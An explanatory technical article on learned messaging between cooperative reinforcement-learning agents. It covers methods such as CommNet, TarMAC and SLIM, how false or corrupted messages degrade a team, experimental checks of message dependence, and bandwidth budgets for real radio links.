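# Attacks and bandwidth limits on messages between cooperating agents

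## How cooperating agents learn to send messages

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and share a reward. Intended applications include drone swarms on search-and-rescue missions, fleets of autonomous vehicles and underwater robots. Each agent senses only its own surroundings, so researchers often add explicit communication, a channel for sending messages that is separate from the agents' actions in the environment. In most such systems, the agents learn what to send in the same training that teaches them how to act, rather than using message content specified in advance.

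Messages can determine whether a team of cooperating agents works. But an attacker can exploit them, and they may need more bandwidth than the radio link has. Designers have to weigh both problems against the benefits of the messages.

### A junction where the cars cannot see each other

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) tests communication on a task in which up to ten cars at a time drive through a four-way road junction on a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each car follows a fixed route and at each time step chooses either gas, which moves it one cell forward, or brake. Two cars in the same cell collide, and the team loses 10 points. For every car, the team also loses 0.01 points at each step, multiplied by the number of steps that car has already spent on the grid, which discourages cars from avoiding collisions by never moving. In the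 harshest version, a car observes only its own position and route.

The standard model for a problem like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines in full. A Dec-POMDP has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. One function gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and everyone's actions, and another gives the probability of what each agent then observes. The whole team shares a single reward function. At the junction, the state is the position and route of every car, and no car observes it. Each agent has to choose its actions from its own history $h_i$, which contains its past observations and actions. The agent's policy is the learned function that makes this choice.

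Splitting the view this way makes the problem far harder. With $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $H$ steps, one agent has $|A|^{|O|^H}$ possible policies by Amato's count. Two actions, two observations and five steps give about four billion policies, and a pair of agents has the square of that number of joint policies. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which in practice means the work grows doubly exponentially in the worst case.

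Messages help because the cars' combined observations fully determine the state of the junction. If every car could broadcast its observation instantly and without loss, the team could plan as if it were a single driver with a full view, a problem that can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the system. Real channels fall short of this, but the gain can still be large. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) quotes a 2019 result in which the cars completed 93.0% of episodes without a crash when they exchanged messages, and at most 30.2% when they did not. The 2023 paper's own repeat of the baseline without messages gave 30.3%.

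### One time step, in order

For a car at the junction, a time step with messages runs as follows.

1. The car observes its position and route and adds them to its history.
2. A neural network encodes the history as a message, usually a short list of numbers.
3. The car transmits the message, and the other cars transmit theirs.
4. The car combines the messages that arrive into one summary, with a plain average or with learned weights.
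5. The policy takes the car's own history and the summary, and picks gas or brake.

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, write this as two functions, one for the message and one for the action:

$$m_i = \mu(h_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi\big(h_i, \{m_j\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

Here $m_i$ is agent $i$'s message, $\mu$ is the encoder, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action $a_i$ from the probabilities given by the policy $\pi$. The agents can exchange messages several times before any of them acts.

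The formula assumes that messages arrive within the time step in which the agents sent them. In many systems, however, an agent acts at step $t$ on messages from step $t-1$. At the junction, such a message can be out of date by one cell, which is the difference between a near miss and a collision. Extra rounds of messages can compensate for the lag, but Canesse and colleagues point out that the traffic grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Exchanging messages within the step avoids the lag but requires the link to deliver every message before the agents can decide.

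### From RIAL and CommNet to attention and graphs

Nearly all of these teams learn under centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including the true state, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of how well the team is doing. After training, each agent acts only on its own inputs. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the idea, and in its strict form the agents do not communicate at run time. Teams with a communication channel relax this restriction by counting the messages an agent receives among its inputs.

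Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two methods for learning messages. One of them, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), treats a message as another kind of action. A network separately estimates the future reward of each environment action and of each message in a small fixed vocabulary, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates. The other agents receive the message one step later. A useful message brings no reward until the receiver responds to it correctly, and until then training discourages the sender from sending it again. Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL on a riddle in which prisoners can communicate only through a light switch. It found an optimal policy for three agents, but with four agents that each trained their own network, it did no better than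 a team without messages.

The other method, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), makes more use of central training. While the agents learn, each message passes as a real number from the sender's network into the receiver's. The receiver's error can then flow back through the channel, so gradient descent, which adjusts network weights in small steps to reduce an error, corrects the sender's weights as well. At run time the agents round the numbers to bits.

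CommNet, the method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, appeared at the same time and keeps the numbers continuous throughout. Each of $J$ agents holds an internal vector $h_j$ (here the network's hidden state, not the raw history) and receives the average of everyone else's:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

The feed-forward version of CommNet does this twice within a time step, while its recurrent version spreads the exchange over successive steps. At the junction, with cars that could see only the neighbouring cells, messages cut the failure rate of the simplest network from 20.6% to 2.2%. With messages but no vision, the cars still succeeded about 90% of the time. Giving the cars a better memory (an LSTM network) instead of messages also cut the failure rate, to 9.4%. On a larger map with four connected junctions, CommNet reduced the failure rate only from 26.9% to 22.5%.

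Averaging gives every message the same weight, and later work set out to change that. In TarMAC, by Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), each message has two parts: a signature $k_i$, which encodes what sort of agent the message is for, and a value $v_i$, which is the content. The receiver computes a query $q_j$ from its own internal state and weights each message by how well query and signature match:

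$$\alpha_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the signature and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. This is the attention mechanism familiar from language models.

Other researchers worked on which agents communicate with each other. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes gates, which are learned switches that an agent uses to decide whether to communicate at a given step. It also describes methods such as GA-Comm and MAGIC, which learn a graph of links for the whole team.

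No method is clearly best. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 papers and concluded that the best choice depends on the problem. The comparison by Canesse and colleagues supports this conclusion. They gave every method the same generous allowance of 64 numbers per agent per step on the medium junction. TarMAC, which uses attention, succeeded 71.0% of the time, and plain CommNet 77.0%. CommFormer, a newer method built on attention and a learned graph, reached 96.0%, and their own design, SLIM, reached 97.2%.

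### Why a receiver cannot check a learned message

Designers of robot soccer teams used to define the messages by hand. Each robot reported its position and its distance from the ball, and a receiver could compare the report with what its own camera showed. A receiver can't check a message learned by gradient descent this way, because the message is a vector of numbers whose meanings are not documented. Training changes the vector in whatever way improves the team's reward, and any code works as long as sender and receiver have learned it together.

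People can sometimes work out what the messages mean after training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran their trained networks on the junction with only two cars and recorded the message vectors whenever one of them braked. Most vectors from the full task were close to zero, as if the cars were silent. Three of the remaining clusters each came from a car in one particular place (in one case, a pair of places) and coincided with the other car braking where a collision threatened. Finding this required control of the whole simulation, and the result holds only for those networks. Wittner describes work that trains messages to align with natural language so that humans can read them, though a readable message could still be false.

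A car that receives a vector meaning roughly "I am at the north entrance" can at most check whether the vector looks like the ones it usually gets, because it has no rule for testing it.

### The test environments

Four kinds of task recur in this field. One is the traffic junction, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues defined in three sizes in 2016. The chance that a new car enters the junction rises during training.

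| Level | Layout | Most cars at once | Chance of a new car at each entry, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 × 7 cells, two one-way roads | 5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Medium | 14 × 14 cells, one four-way junction | 10 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Hard | 18 × 18 cells, four connected junctions | 20 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

The score is the share of episodes without a collision. The task's details vary between papers. The original medium task let cars see the cells around them, whereas *MUTE* (2026) and *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) remove vision altogether. *MUTE* also applies a fixed penalty per step and allows 80 steps on the hard level. Success rates are therefore safest to compare within one paper.

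In predator-prey, agents with a small field of view search a grid for prey. The version in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018) has one prey that never moves, and the score is the average number of steps to reach it, so a lower score is better. Memory matters here because it is useful to know which cells agents searched earlier and found empty, and no agent's current observation contains that information. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) uses the same name for a different game, with three moving prey that are faster than the predators, so no predator can catch one alone.

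Navigation takes place in a bounded continuous space rather than on a grid. Each agent has its own goal and observes its position, velocity and distance from that goal, but not the other agents. It steers by accelerating and has momentum, so it cannot stop at once. The reward grows with progress towards the goal, and collisions bring a large penalty.

In combat tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit of one army and sees only within a limited radius, while the game's built-in opponent commands the other army. The usual score is the share of battles won. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a much simpler battle of the same kind, five against five on a 15 by 15 grid. Messages raised the win rate of their simplest network from 34.2% to 44.5%, but the spread between training runs was 13 points, so this gain is less certain than the one at the junction.

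### Two weaknesses of the channel

A message is an input to the receiver's policy, and someone other than the sender may be able to change its contents. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) describe how a false message enters the summary that the receiver computes and shifts its estimates of what each action is worth. If a different action now has the highest estimate, the receiver takes it. The attacker may be an outsider on the link or in control of a team member, and does not need access to the victim's sensors or software. Lee and colleagues replaced every message at a medium-sized junction with random numbers, and performance fell by about 60%. They call this a worst case, and it does corrupt every message, but an attacker with the same access who chose the numbers to cause a crash could do at least as much damage.

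The channel also has limited capacity, because radios that share a frequency have to take turns and the frequency carries only so many bits per second. In the 2019 junction result, each message was a vector of 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number, ten cars produce about 41,000 bits per time step, or about 410 kilobits per second if they decide ten times a second, not counting packet headers or repeats. A home network can easily carry that much data, but it is a heavy load for an underwater modem. Using fewer bits per number reduces the load but can hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues cut an already trained team from 32 bits per number to 8 or 2, performance dropped by roughly 10 to 30%.

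Agents that coordinate implicitly send no messages at run time. They rely on what they learned in training or what they observe of each other. Some implicit methods, including that of Lee and colleagues, still use messages during training and remove them before deployment.

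## Measuring how much a team depends on its messages

A designer needs to know how much a team gains from its messages, and how much it loses when they go wrong, before choosing a radio link or a defence. The traffic-junction experiment by Lee and colleagues is a convenient place to start because it covers both a poor link and an attack, and because it omits a comparison that changes how its results should be interpreted.

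### The junction experiment of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues used the medium-sized junction with cars that cannot see each other, and ran each episode for 40 steps. The trained team succeeded almost every time when its messages were intact. Lee and colleagues then degraded the channel in two ways without retraining the team.

To imitate limited bandwidth, they cut each message element $m$ from 32 bits to $n = 8$ or $n = 2$ bits by rounding:

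$$\hat m = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^n - 1)\,m\big)}{2^n - 1}$$

Rounding reduced the team's success by about 10 to 30%. The simulated attack, which drew every message from a uniform random distribution, reduced it by about 60%, so roughly 40% of episodes ended without a collision. An attacker who optimised the numbers could cause more collisions.

The rounding test measures the effect of a sudden change in message format. Rounding moves an element by at most 1/510 with 8 bits and at most 1/6 with 2 bits. The team trained without rounded messages, so part of the loss may occur because the policy had no chance to learn to tolerate them. Training for the link's real precision (the subject of the next section) might recover some of it. The paper labels these conditions in bits per second, but the rounding only shortens each number, and the cars send as many messages as before.

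Lee and colleagues do not describe a team that learned to drive the junction without messages, which is the comparison that matters most. If such a team would succeed in 5% of episodes, even a team with a fully corrupted channel does better than one that never had a channel. If it would succeed in 80%, the corrupted messages have halved the success rate that the cars could have reached on their own.

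Other papers on the junction do include a team without messages, but their results differ too much to fill the gap:

| Work | Level | Success without messages | Success with messages, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Medium | 79.4 to 90.6% | 92.4 to 98.4% |
| *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* | Medium | 3.4% | 54.3 to 89.3% |
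| *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* | Medium | 79.2% | 78.1 to over 97% |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Hard | 73.1% | 77.5 to 78.9% |
| *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* | Hard | 35.0 to 47.0% | 50.2 to 72.4% |
| *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* | Hard | 48.1% | 40.5 to over 90% |
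| Das and colleagues | Hard | 74.1% | 78.9 to 97.1% |

At the medium level alone, the success rate without messages ranges from 3.4% to 90.6%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the cars can see. The 3.4% is for cars with no vision, a setting chosen so that the task would require communication. This version is the closest to the one Lee and colleagues used, but theirs also lets cars make U-turns. A baseline is therefore safe to use only if it was trained on exactly the same task.

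### Five conditions to run

A fuller test compares the trained team under four message conditions with a second team that never had a channel.

1. Intact: run the trained team as it is.
2. Silence: replace every element of every message with zero.
3. Random: replace each message with random values that have the same mean and spread as the real ones.
4. Swap: deliver genuine messages recorded in a different episode, so that the values are realistic but the meaning is wrong.
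5. No channel: train a new team from scratch without messages, on the same task and with the same amount of training.

Each condition should use the same starting positions and the same sequence of arriving cars, so that the tester can compare results episode by episode. It also helps to install the code that alters messages before the first run and have it pass them unchanged. If the scores differ from the original ones, the test code itself is affecting the team's performance.

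It is hard to tell how much a trained team depends on its messages by silencing them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, point out that neural networks are sensitive to changes in the kind of input they receive, so a network may fail on a row of zeros merely because it never saw one in training, even if the messages held nothing useful. They therefore recommend training each method with and without a channel when comparing rewards.

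How unusual an all-zero message is depends on how the agents encode their messages. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents whose messages reach the receiver as one-hot vectors. These have exactly one element equal to 1, so an all-zero vector is not a valid message, and a drop in performance when zeros replace the messages could be a reaction to malformed input. Performance also dropped significantly when random values replaced the messages, with 100 trials per condition, which makes it more convincing that the agents used their messages.

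*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) has the opposite problem. Its two agents each send a single bit and must reach two different goals on a 6 by 6 grid. To remove communication, the experiment sets every message to 0, but 0 is also one of the two ordinary messages. The test therefore simulates a sender that always sends the same message, and the receiver still gets an input it has learned to use.

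The random test replaces messages with noise, which removes their meaning but can keep some of their statistical properties, depending on how the noise is drawn. The uniform numbers used at the junction may not resemble real messages. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies language models that pass vectors to one another, draws noise with the same mean and variance as the real messages in that round. This helps separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of unusually large or small numbers. But matched noise can still combine vector elements in ways that no real message does.

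Swapped messages avoid that problem because each one is a real message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* swapped messages between test cases while keeping the receiver's prompt, private information and correct answer fixed. On one question-answering task, it swapped messages only between cases with different correct answers, since a message from a case with the same answer might still help. At the junction, the equivalent swap replaces "a car is approaching from the north" with a message from an episode in which the north road was clear.

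A junction episode lasts many steps, so one false message can change a car's position and make the later recorded messages fit the situation even less well. To measure the effect of a single false message, the tester can swap messages at one step only and compare the next actions with and without the swap. Swapping messages at every step measures the damage to the whole episode.

The differences between conditions can then be read as follows.

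| Comparison | What a large drop from the first to the second indicates |
|---|---|
| Intact, then no channel | Communication improves this team on this task |
| Intact, then silence | The trained team copes badly with a dead link |
| Silence, then swap | Plausible false messages do more harm than none |
| No channel, then swap | A misinformed team does worse than one that never communicated |

If the intact team beats the team without a channel but performs just as well when its messages are silenced, replaced with noise or swapped, the messages probably helped only during training. The designer could then switch the channel off at run time.

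### Checking whether anyone listens

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication. In positive signalling, an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. In positive listening, messages change what the receiver does. Signalling is easier to detect, and most of the measures they found in earlier work detect only signalling.

In their main experiment, agents signal without listening. Two agents play a one-round game with a randomly drawn table of payoffs, exchanging symbols and then choosing actions at the same time. In games with four actions per agent, an agent's message revealed something about its own next action. The mutual information between the two, which is zero when they are unrelated, was 0.510. The experimenters then trained agents whose messages they replaced with random symbols before delivery, so that no receiver could benefit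 from them. The mutual information was 0.487, the same within the margin of error, and the rewards were also about the same.

The network's design caused this. The outputs for messages and actions shared earlier layers, which had learned to separate situations by the action each one called for, so even an untrained message output reflected that separation. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate networks, the value fell to 0.124 in these games and to nearly zero in smaller and larger ones. The players had partly conflicting interests, unlike a team with a shared reward, but Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same effect can occur wherever messages and actions share layers.

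To measure listening directly, they propose the causal influence of communication. The tester holds the receiver's observation $o$ fixed, substitutes each possible message $m$ in turn, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions $a$ change:

$$I(o) = \sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a \mid o,m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid o,m)}{p(a \mid o)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender would send $m$, and $p(a \mid o)$ is the receiver's action probability averaged over messages. The tester averages $I(o)$ over many situations. If messages never affect actions, the formula gives zero. The values Lowe and colleagues report have a different minimum, the logarithm of the number of possible messages. In the four-action games, 97.9% of cases were within 2% of that minimum.

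The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* treats high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for listening. Measuring influence over only one step can still miss a message that changes an action several steps later. A tester also cannot substitute every possible message when messages are vectors of real numbers. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a small set of messages from the sender's policy and following the receivers over a limited number of steps.

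A channel with low influence can still be unsafe. The receivers in the games practically ignored ordinary messages, yet their networks' weights on the message inputs were about as large as those on the payoffs. An attacker who can send values outside the ordinary range might therefore still change the decision. The tester can rule out any effect only if the message weights are exactly zero.

### Benefit, harm and the break-even point

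Comparison with a no-channel team splits the drop under attack into two parts. In an invented example, a team succeeds in 98% of episodes with intact messages and 40% under attack, while a team trained without a channel succeeds in 75%. The attack lowers the success rate by 58 percentage points. Of these, 23 points come from losing the benefit of communication, and the other 35 come from harm done by the false messages.

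If an attacker strikes in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the communicating team succeeds on average in $98(1-p) + 40p$ per cent. This exceeds 75% only if

$$p < \frac{98 - 75}{98 - 40} = \frac{23}{58} \approx 40\%$$

In general, with success rates $S$ for the three cases, the channel pays as long as

$$p < \frac{S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{no channel}}}{S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{attack}}}$$

The same formula shows how much the result depends on the baseline, which Lee and colleagues left out. Suppose their intact team succeeds in 100% of episodes and their corrupted team in 40%. With the 3.4% baseline from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, the limit is above 1, so the channel is worth having even if random noise replaces the messages in every episode. With the 79.2% baseline from *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent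 Cooperation*, the channel is worth having only if noise replaces the messages in less than about 35% of episodes. Neither baseline comes from the same junction, so these figures illustrate the range but do not establish whether the channel is worth having for that team.

Stronger attacks and unreliable links both lower the limit. If an optimised attack cut the invented team's success to 10%, the limit would fall from 40% to 26%. Suppose instead that the team faces the original attack, but the link fails in a fifth of episodes and the trained team succeeds in 60% of those. The channel is then worth having only if the attacker strikes in fewer than about 27% of all episodes.

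The calculation treats every failure as equally bad. Where a collision is much worse than a delay, the designer should replace success rates with expected harm. The calculation also treats $p$ as a known frequency, but a determined attacker may strike in every episode, or only in the few where a failure does the most harm. Against such an attacker, the designer should give more weight to the result under attack than to an average.

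### How the measurements go wrong

A large drop under silence or noise does not prove that the task needs messages, because agents may learn to rely on messages for information they could have obtained another way. In the games of Lowe and colleagues, a separate network could predict the opponent's action almost as accurately without the opponent's message as with it, because the payoffs already contained much the same information. At the junction, a better memory can replace part of what messages provide. In tests by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, adding messages improved the simplest network by 18.4 points but the LSTM by only 7.8.

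Messages can help even when every agent has a complete view of the situation. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that must swap places through a corridor one cell wide, so one has to wait while the other goes. Both know everything relevant, but if each picks at random between the two actions, they choose a workable pair only about half the time. The paper's agents exchange provisional choices and revise them over several rounds before moving. Their joint choices were workable 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve. A tester who checked only whether messages carried missing observations would overlook this use of the channel.

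The result also depends on which team without messages is used for comparison. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* compares CommNet with IC3Net, which at the junction differs mainly in rewarding each car individually. On the hard level, CommNet beat its counterpart without messages by only 3.2 points (50.2% against 47.0%), while IC3Net beat its own by 37.4 (72.4% against 35.0%). Comparing teams that differ only in the channel isolates what messages contribute, but a designer deciding whether to build the channel should compare against the best available team without one. Here that is CommNet's counterpart, at 47.0%, which reduces IC3Net's advantage to 25.4 points.

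Communication can also make a team perform worse. In a StarCraft task from the same paper, ten units search a map for one enemy. CommNet found it in 9.2% of episodes, while the matching team without messages found it in 18.0%. In videos of the similar predator-prey task, CommNet agents gathered at one point before they explored, and the paper suggests that the same behavior slowed the StarCraft search.

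A team may also ignore its messages even when the statistics suggest that it uses them. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, one agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% after a 1. But both agents could see the whole grid, so the layout might have influenced the message and the receiver's action separately. Setting all messages to 0 in a follow-up test reduced success only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents had limited vision, success fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. Hill and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the agents use the messages, but their tables give no margins of error. At a success rate near 89%, a gap of 0.8 points would need about 12,000 independent episodes per condition to reach two standard errors.

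More episodes cannot make up for too few training runs, because two teams with the same design can learn different habits if their networks start from different random weights (different seeds). Over five runs, the simplest no-message network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues failed in 20.6% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. A conventional 95% interval for that average is roughly 3% to 38%. The benefit of adding messages to this network is therefore uncertain by more than 30 points, even though the version with messages gave consistent results.

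*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* evaluates each method on 10,000 episodes, which leaves a sampling error of about half a point. Its no-message team beat IC3Net by 1.1 points on the medium junction and by 7.6 on the hard one. Sampling error cannot easily explain the 7.6-point gap, but variation between training runs could, since the earlier tests of IC3Net on the hard level had a spread of 9.6 points across five runs.

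If the standard deviation between runs is 14 points for both teams, a tester needs about 30 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* uses a paired bootstrap for its message tests on a single trained team, resampling the test cases 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between conditions each time. A claim about a training method requires resampling whole training runs as well as episodes.

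## Fitting messages into a bandwidth budget

Once a designer knows that messages help a team, the next step is to check whether the link can carry them. Research papers usually report how many numbers each message contains or what percentage of communication a method saves. A radio's limit is in bits per second, and the load on it also depends on how often the agents send messages, how many copies they send and how much addressing data each packet carries.

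### Working out the load

Suppose ten agents each broadcast 64 numbers of 32 bits, ten times a second. Each message contains 2,048 bits and the team sends 100 messages a second, which makes 204.8 kbit/s. In general, the load $R$ in bits per second is

$$R = n f k c\,(b d + h)$$

for $n$ agents that act $f$ times a second and exchange messages in $k$ rounds each time. A message contains $d$ numbers of $b$ bits plus a header of $h$ bits. The sender transmits it $c$ times, which is once for a broadcast and $n-1$ times if every receiver needs its own copy.

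| Design | Content only | With 28-byte headers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 numbers of 32 bits, one broadcast | 204.8 kbit/s | 227.2 kbit/s |
| The same, two rounds per step | 409.6 kbit/s | 454.4 kbit/s |
| The same, one round, separate copies to nine receivers | 1,843.2 kbit/s | 2,044.8 kbit/s |
| 64 numbers of 2 bits, one broadcast | 12.8 kbit/s | 35.2 kbit/s |
| A single 4-bit code, one broadcast | 0.4 kbit/s | 22.8 kbit/s |

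The last column is based on the headers of UDP over IPv4, a common way to send short messages on a computer network. These headers take 28 bytes, or 224 bits, per packet, and the radio adds its own framing. With full-precision messages, the headers add about a tenth to the load. With 2-bit numbers, the headers are larger than the content, so a sixteenfold cut in precision reduces the total only about sixfold. When the whole message is 4 bits, the headers are 56 times as large as the content.

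When messages are short, sending fewer packets therefore saves more bandwidth than shrinking them further. A packet in the 2-bit design has 352 bits. Sending only every second step saves an average of 176 bits per step, while halving the content saves 64. Agents can also combine messages from several steps into one packet, but then the earlier ones arrive late.

Data rates on real links differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Vehicle radios using the IEEE 802.11p standard have nominal rates of 3 to 27 Mbit/s. LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio standard, offers roughly 0.3 to 50 kbit/s. Under water, where agents have to communicate by sound, the NATO standard JANUS carries about 80 bit/s in its basic form, and faster commercial modems reach tens of kilobits per second.

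The vehicle radio's nominal data rate is high enough for every design in the table, although the ten cars would share the channel with every other vehicle in range. LoRaWAN cannot carry the 32-bit designs. The 2-bit design fits under its top rate, but each agent would transmit nearly 5% of the time, even with LoRaWAN's shorter header of at least 13 bytes, and parts of the European band limit a transmitter to 1%. At 80 bit/s, an underwater robot takes 1.6 seconds to send a 128-bit message, so ten robots taking turns need 16 seconds for one round. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, which adds a delay of more than half a second over a kilometre, or six to seven steps for a team that acts ten times a second.

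### A budget counted in numbers

Papers that compare communication methods often give each method a different amount of traffic. To prevent this, Canesse and colleagues define a normalised bandwidth budget $\beta$, which limits each agent at each time step:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team an agent transmits to, $k$ is the number of rounds per step, and $d$ is the number of values in a message. The first design in the table above has $\beta = 64$. Two rounds of 32 values, or 128 values sent to half the team, would use the same budget.

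The formula omits several parts of the real load. Canesse and colleagues list packet headers, quantisation, latency, routing, packet loss and competition for the channel. The factor $\sigma$ is also accurate only if reaching fewer agents uses less bandwidth. This is true when the sender transmits a separate copy to each agent, but a radio broadcast takes the same airtime whether half the team listens or all of it.

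The budget counts numbers instead of bits, and a single 32-bit number can in principle identify any cell of the 14 by 14 junction, which takes only 8 bits. A team that still performs well at $\beta = 1$ may therefore depend on the precision of that one number and fail on a link that carries only 4 bits of it.

### When one vector serves both message and policy

In some designs, such as CommNet, an agent sends the same vector that its policy uses to choose an action. If the bandwidth budget limits this vector to four numbers, the other agents receive less information, and the agent must also compress its own view of the situation to the same size. The second loss is avoidable, because an agent's own observation never has to cross the link.

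SLIM, the design of Canesse and colleagues, separates the two. A first network encodes the observation as a vector $\tilde{o}_i$. A second network compresses that vector into a message of $d$ numbers, which the agent broadcasts. An attention block combines the messages that arrive in the same step into a summary $\tilde{m}_i$, and the policy picks an action from both vectors:

$$a_i \sim \pi(\tilde{o}_i, \tilde{m}_i)$$

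The networks keep their internal width of 128 no matter how small $d$ is. SLIM can also store all past messages, each marked with its sender and time, and apply the attention block to all of them. Canesse and colleagues use this store in the predator-prey task, where memory matters, and switch it off in the junction task.

With a generous budget of $\beta = 64$, SLIM had the best average on every task, including the medium junction reported earlier:

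| Task and measure | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy junction, success | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Easy predator-prey, steps (lower is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Medium predator-prey, steps (lower is better) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Navigation, reward | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | did not converge | 0.81 |

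Each figure averages four training runs, and some spreads are wide (29.6 points for TarMAC on the easy junction). SLIM's lead over CommFormer in easy predator-prey is too small to be meaningful. The gap was much larger in navigation with 20 agents, where SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02.

Canesse and colleagues then retrained every method at budgets from 64 down to 1, halving each time. CommNet and IC3Net either did worse at every budget or collapsed quickly. CommFormer, which needs two rounds, lost much of its performance, and its dense version could not meet $\beta = 1$. SLIM lost little, apart from a small drop at the junction under the tightest limits. Cutting its messages from 64 numbers to eight raised the steps it needed from 4.97 to 5.01 in easy predator-prey and from 12.57 to 13.1 in medium.

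These comparisons use equal budgets, which is rare in this field, but they do not prove that keeping messages separate from the policy's own vector causes SLIM's advantage. TarMAC also keeps them separate, and its performance still fell at low budgets on every task except navigation. TarMAC's messages arrive one step late, while SLIM's arrive within the step, so timing may explain part of the difference. The tests also include no team without messages, so it is unclear how much of SLIM's success at $\beta = 1$ depends on the one number it sends.

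### Fewer bits: sending a code instead of a vector

The simplest way to save bits is to round each number in the message. Lee and colleagues rounded only after training. Rounding during training is awkward because a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so gradient descent gets no signal. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the message but ignores the rounding when updating the weights.

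Vector quantisation goes further and replaces the whole vector with one entry from a shared list. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, use a list, called a codebook, of 16 vectors with 64 numbers each. The sender encodes its observation as a vector $z$, finds the nearest codebook entry $c_k$, and transmits only its position in the list:

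$$m = \arg\min_k \lVert z - c_k \rVert$$

With a 16-entry codebook, a message takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The receiver looks up the entry in its own copy, which uses about 4 kilobytes of memory. Training moves each entry towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. Training can leave many entries unused, but here fewer than 5% were.

The test is a search-and-rescue task on a 20 by 20 grid, where four agents look for targets and each sees a 5 by 5 area. The paper's main claims are 181.8% more successes than without communication and 71.4% less traffic than with full communication. Both are correct, but they use different baselines:

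| Method | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 13.8% | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Full observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Codebook with a gate | 38.8% | 800 |

The codebook scores 12.3 points higher than the fixed schedule, the baseline closest to it in budget. Its lead over the full-observation baseline is less certain. That baseline reached 36.1% when Farooq and Iqbal gave it a network as large as their own. They call the remaining gap significant at $p = 0.048$, although they had set their threshold at 0.01. All results come from one synthetic task, with eight training runs per method.

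A smaller codebook reduced success to 36.2% at 600 bits, and a larger one raised it only to 39.1% at about 1,200. At 4 bits per message, 800 bits is about 200 messages, and sending each in its own packet would add 44,800 bits of UDP and IPv4 headers. On such a network, most of the saving would have to come from sending fewer messages.

### Less information: the link between bandwidth and entropy

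A designer can limit messages either by fixing the number of bits or by training agents to put less information into them. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called IMAC, which takes the second approach and derives its limit from the physics of the channel.

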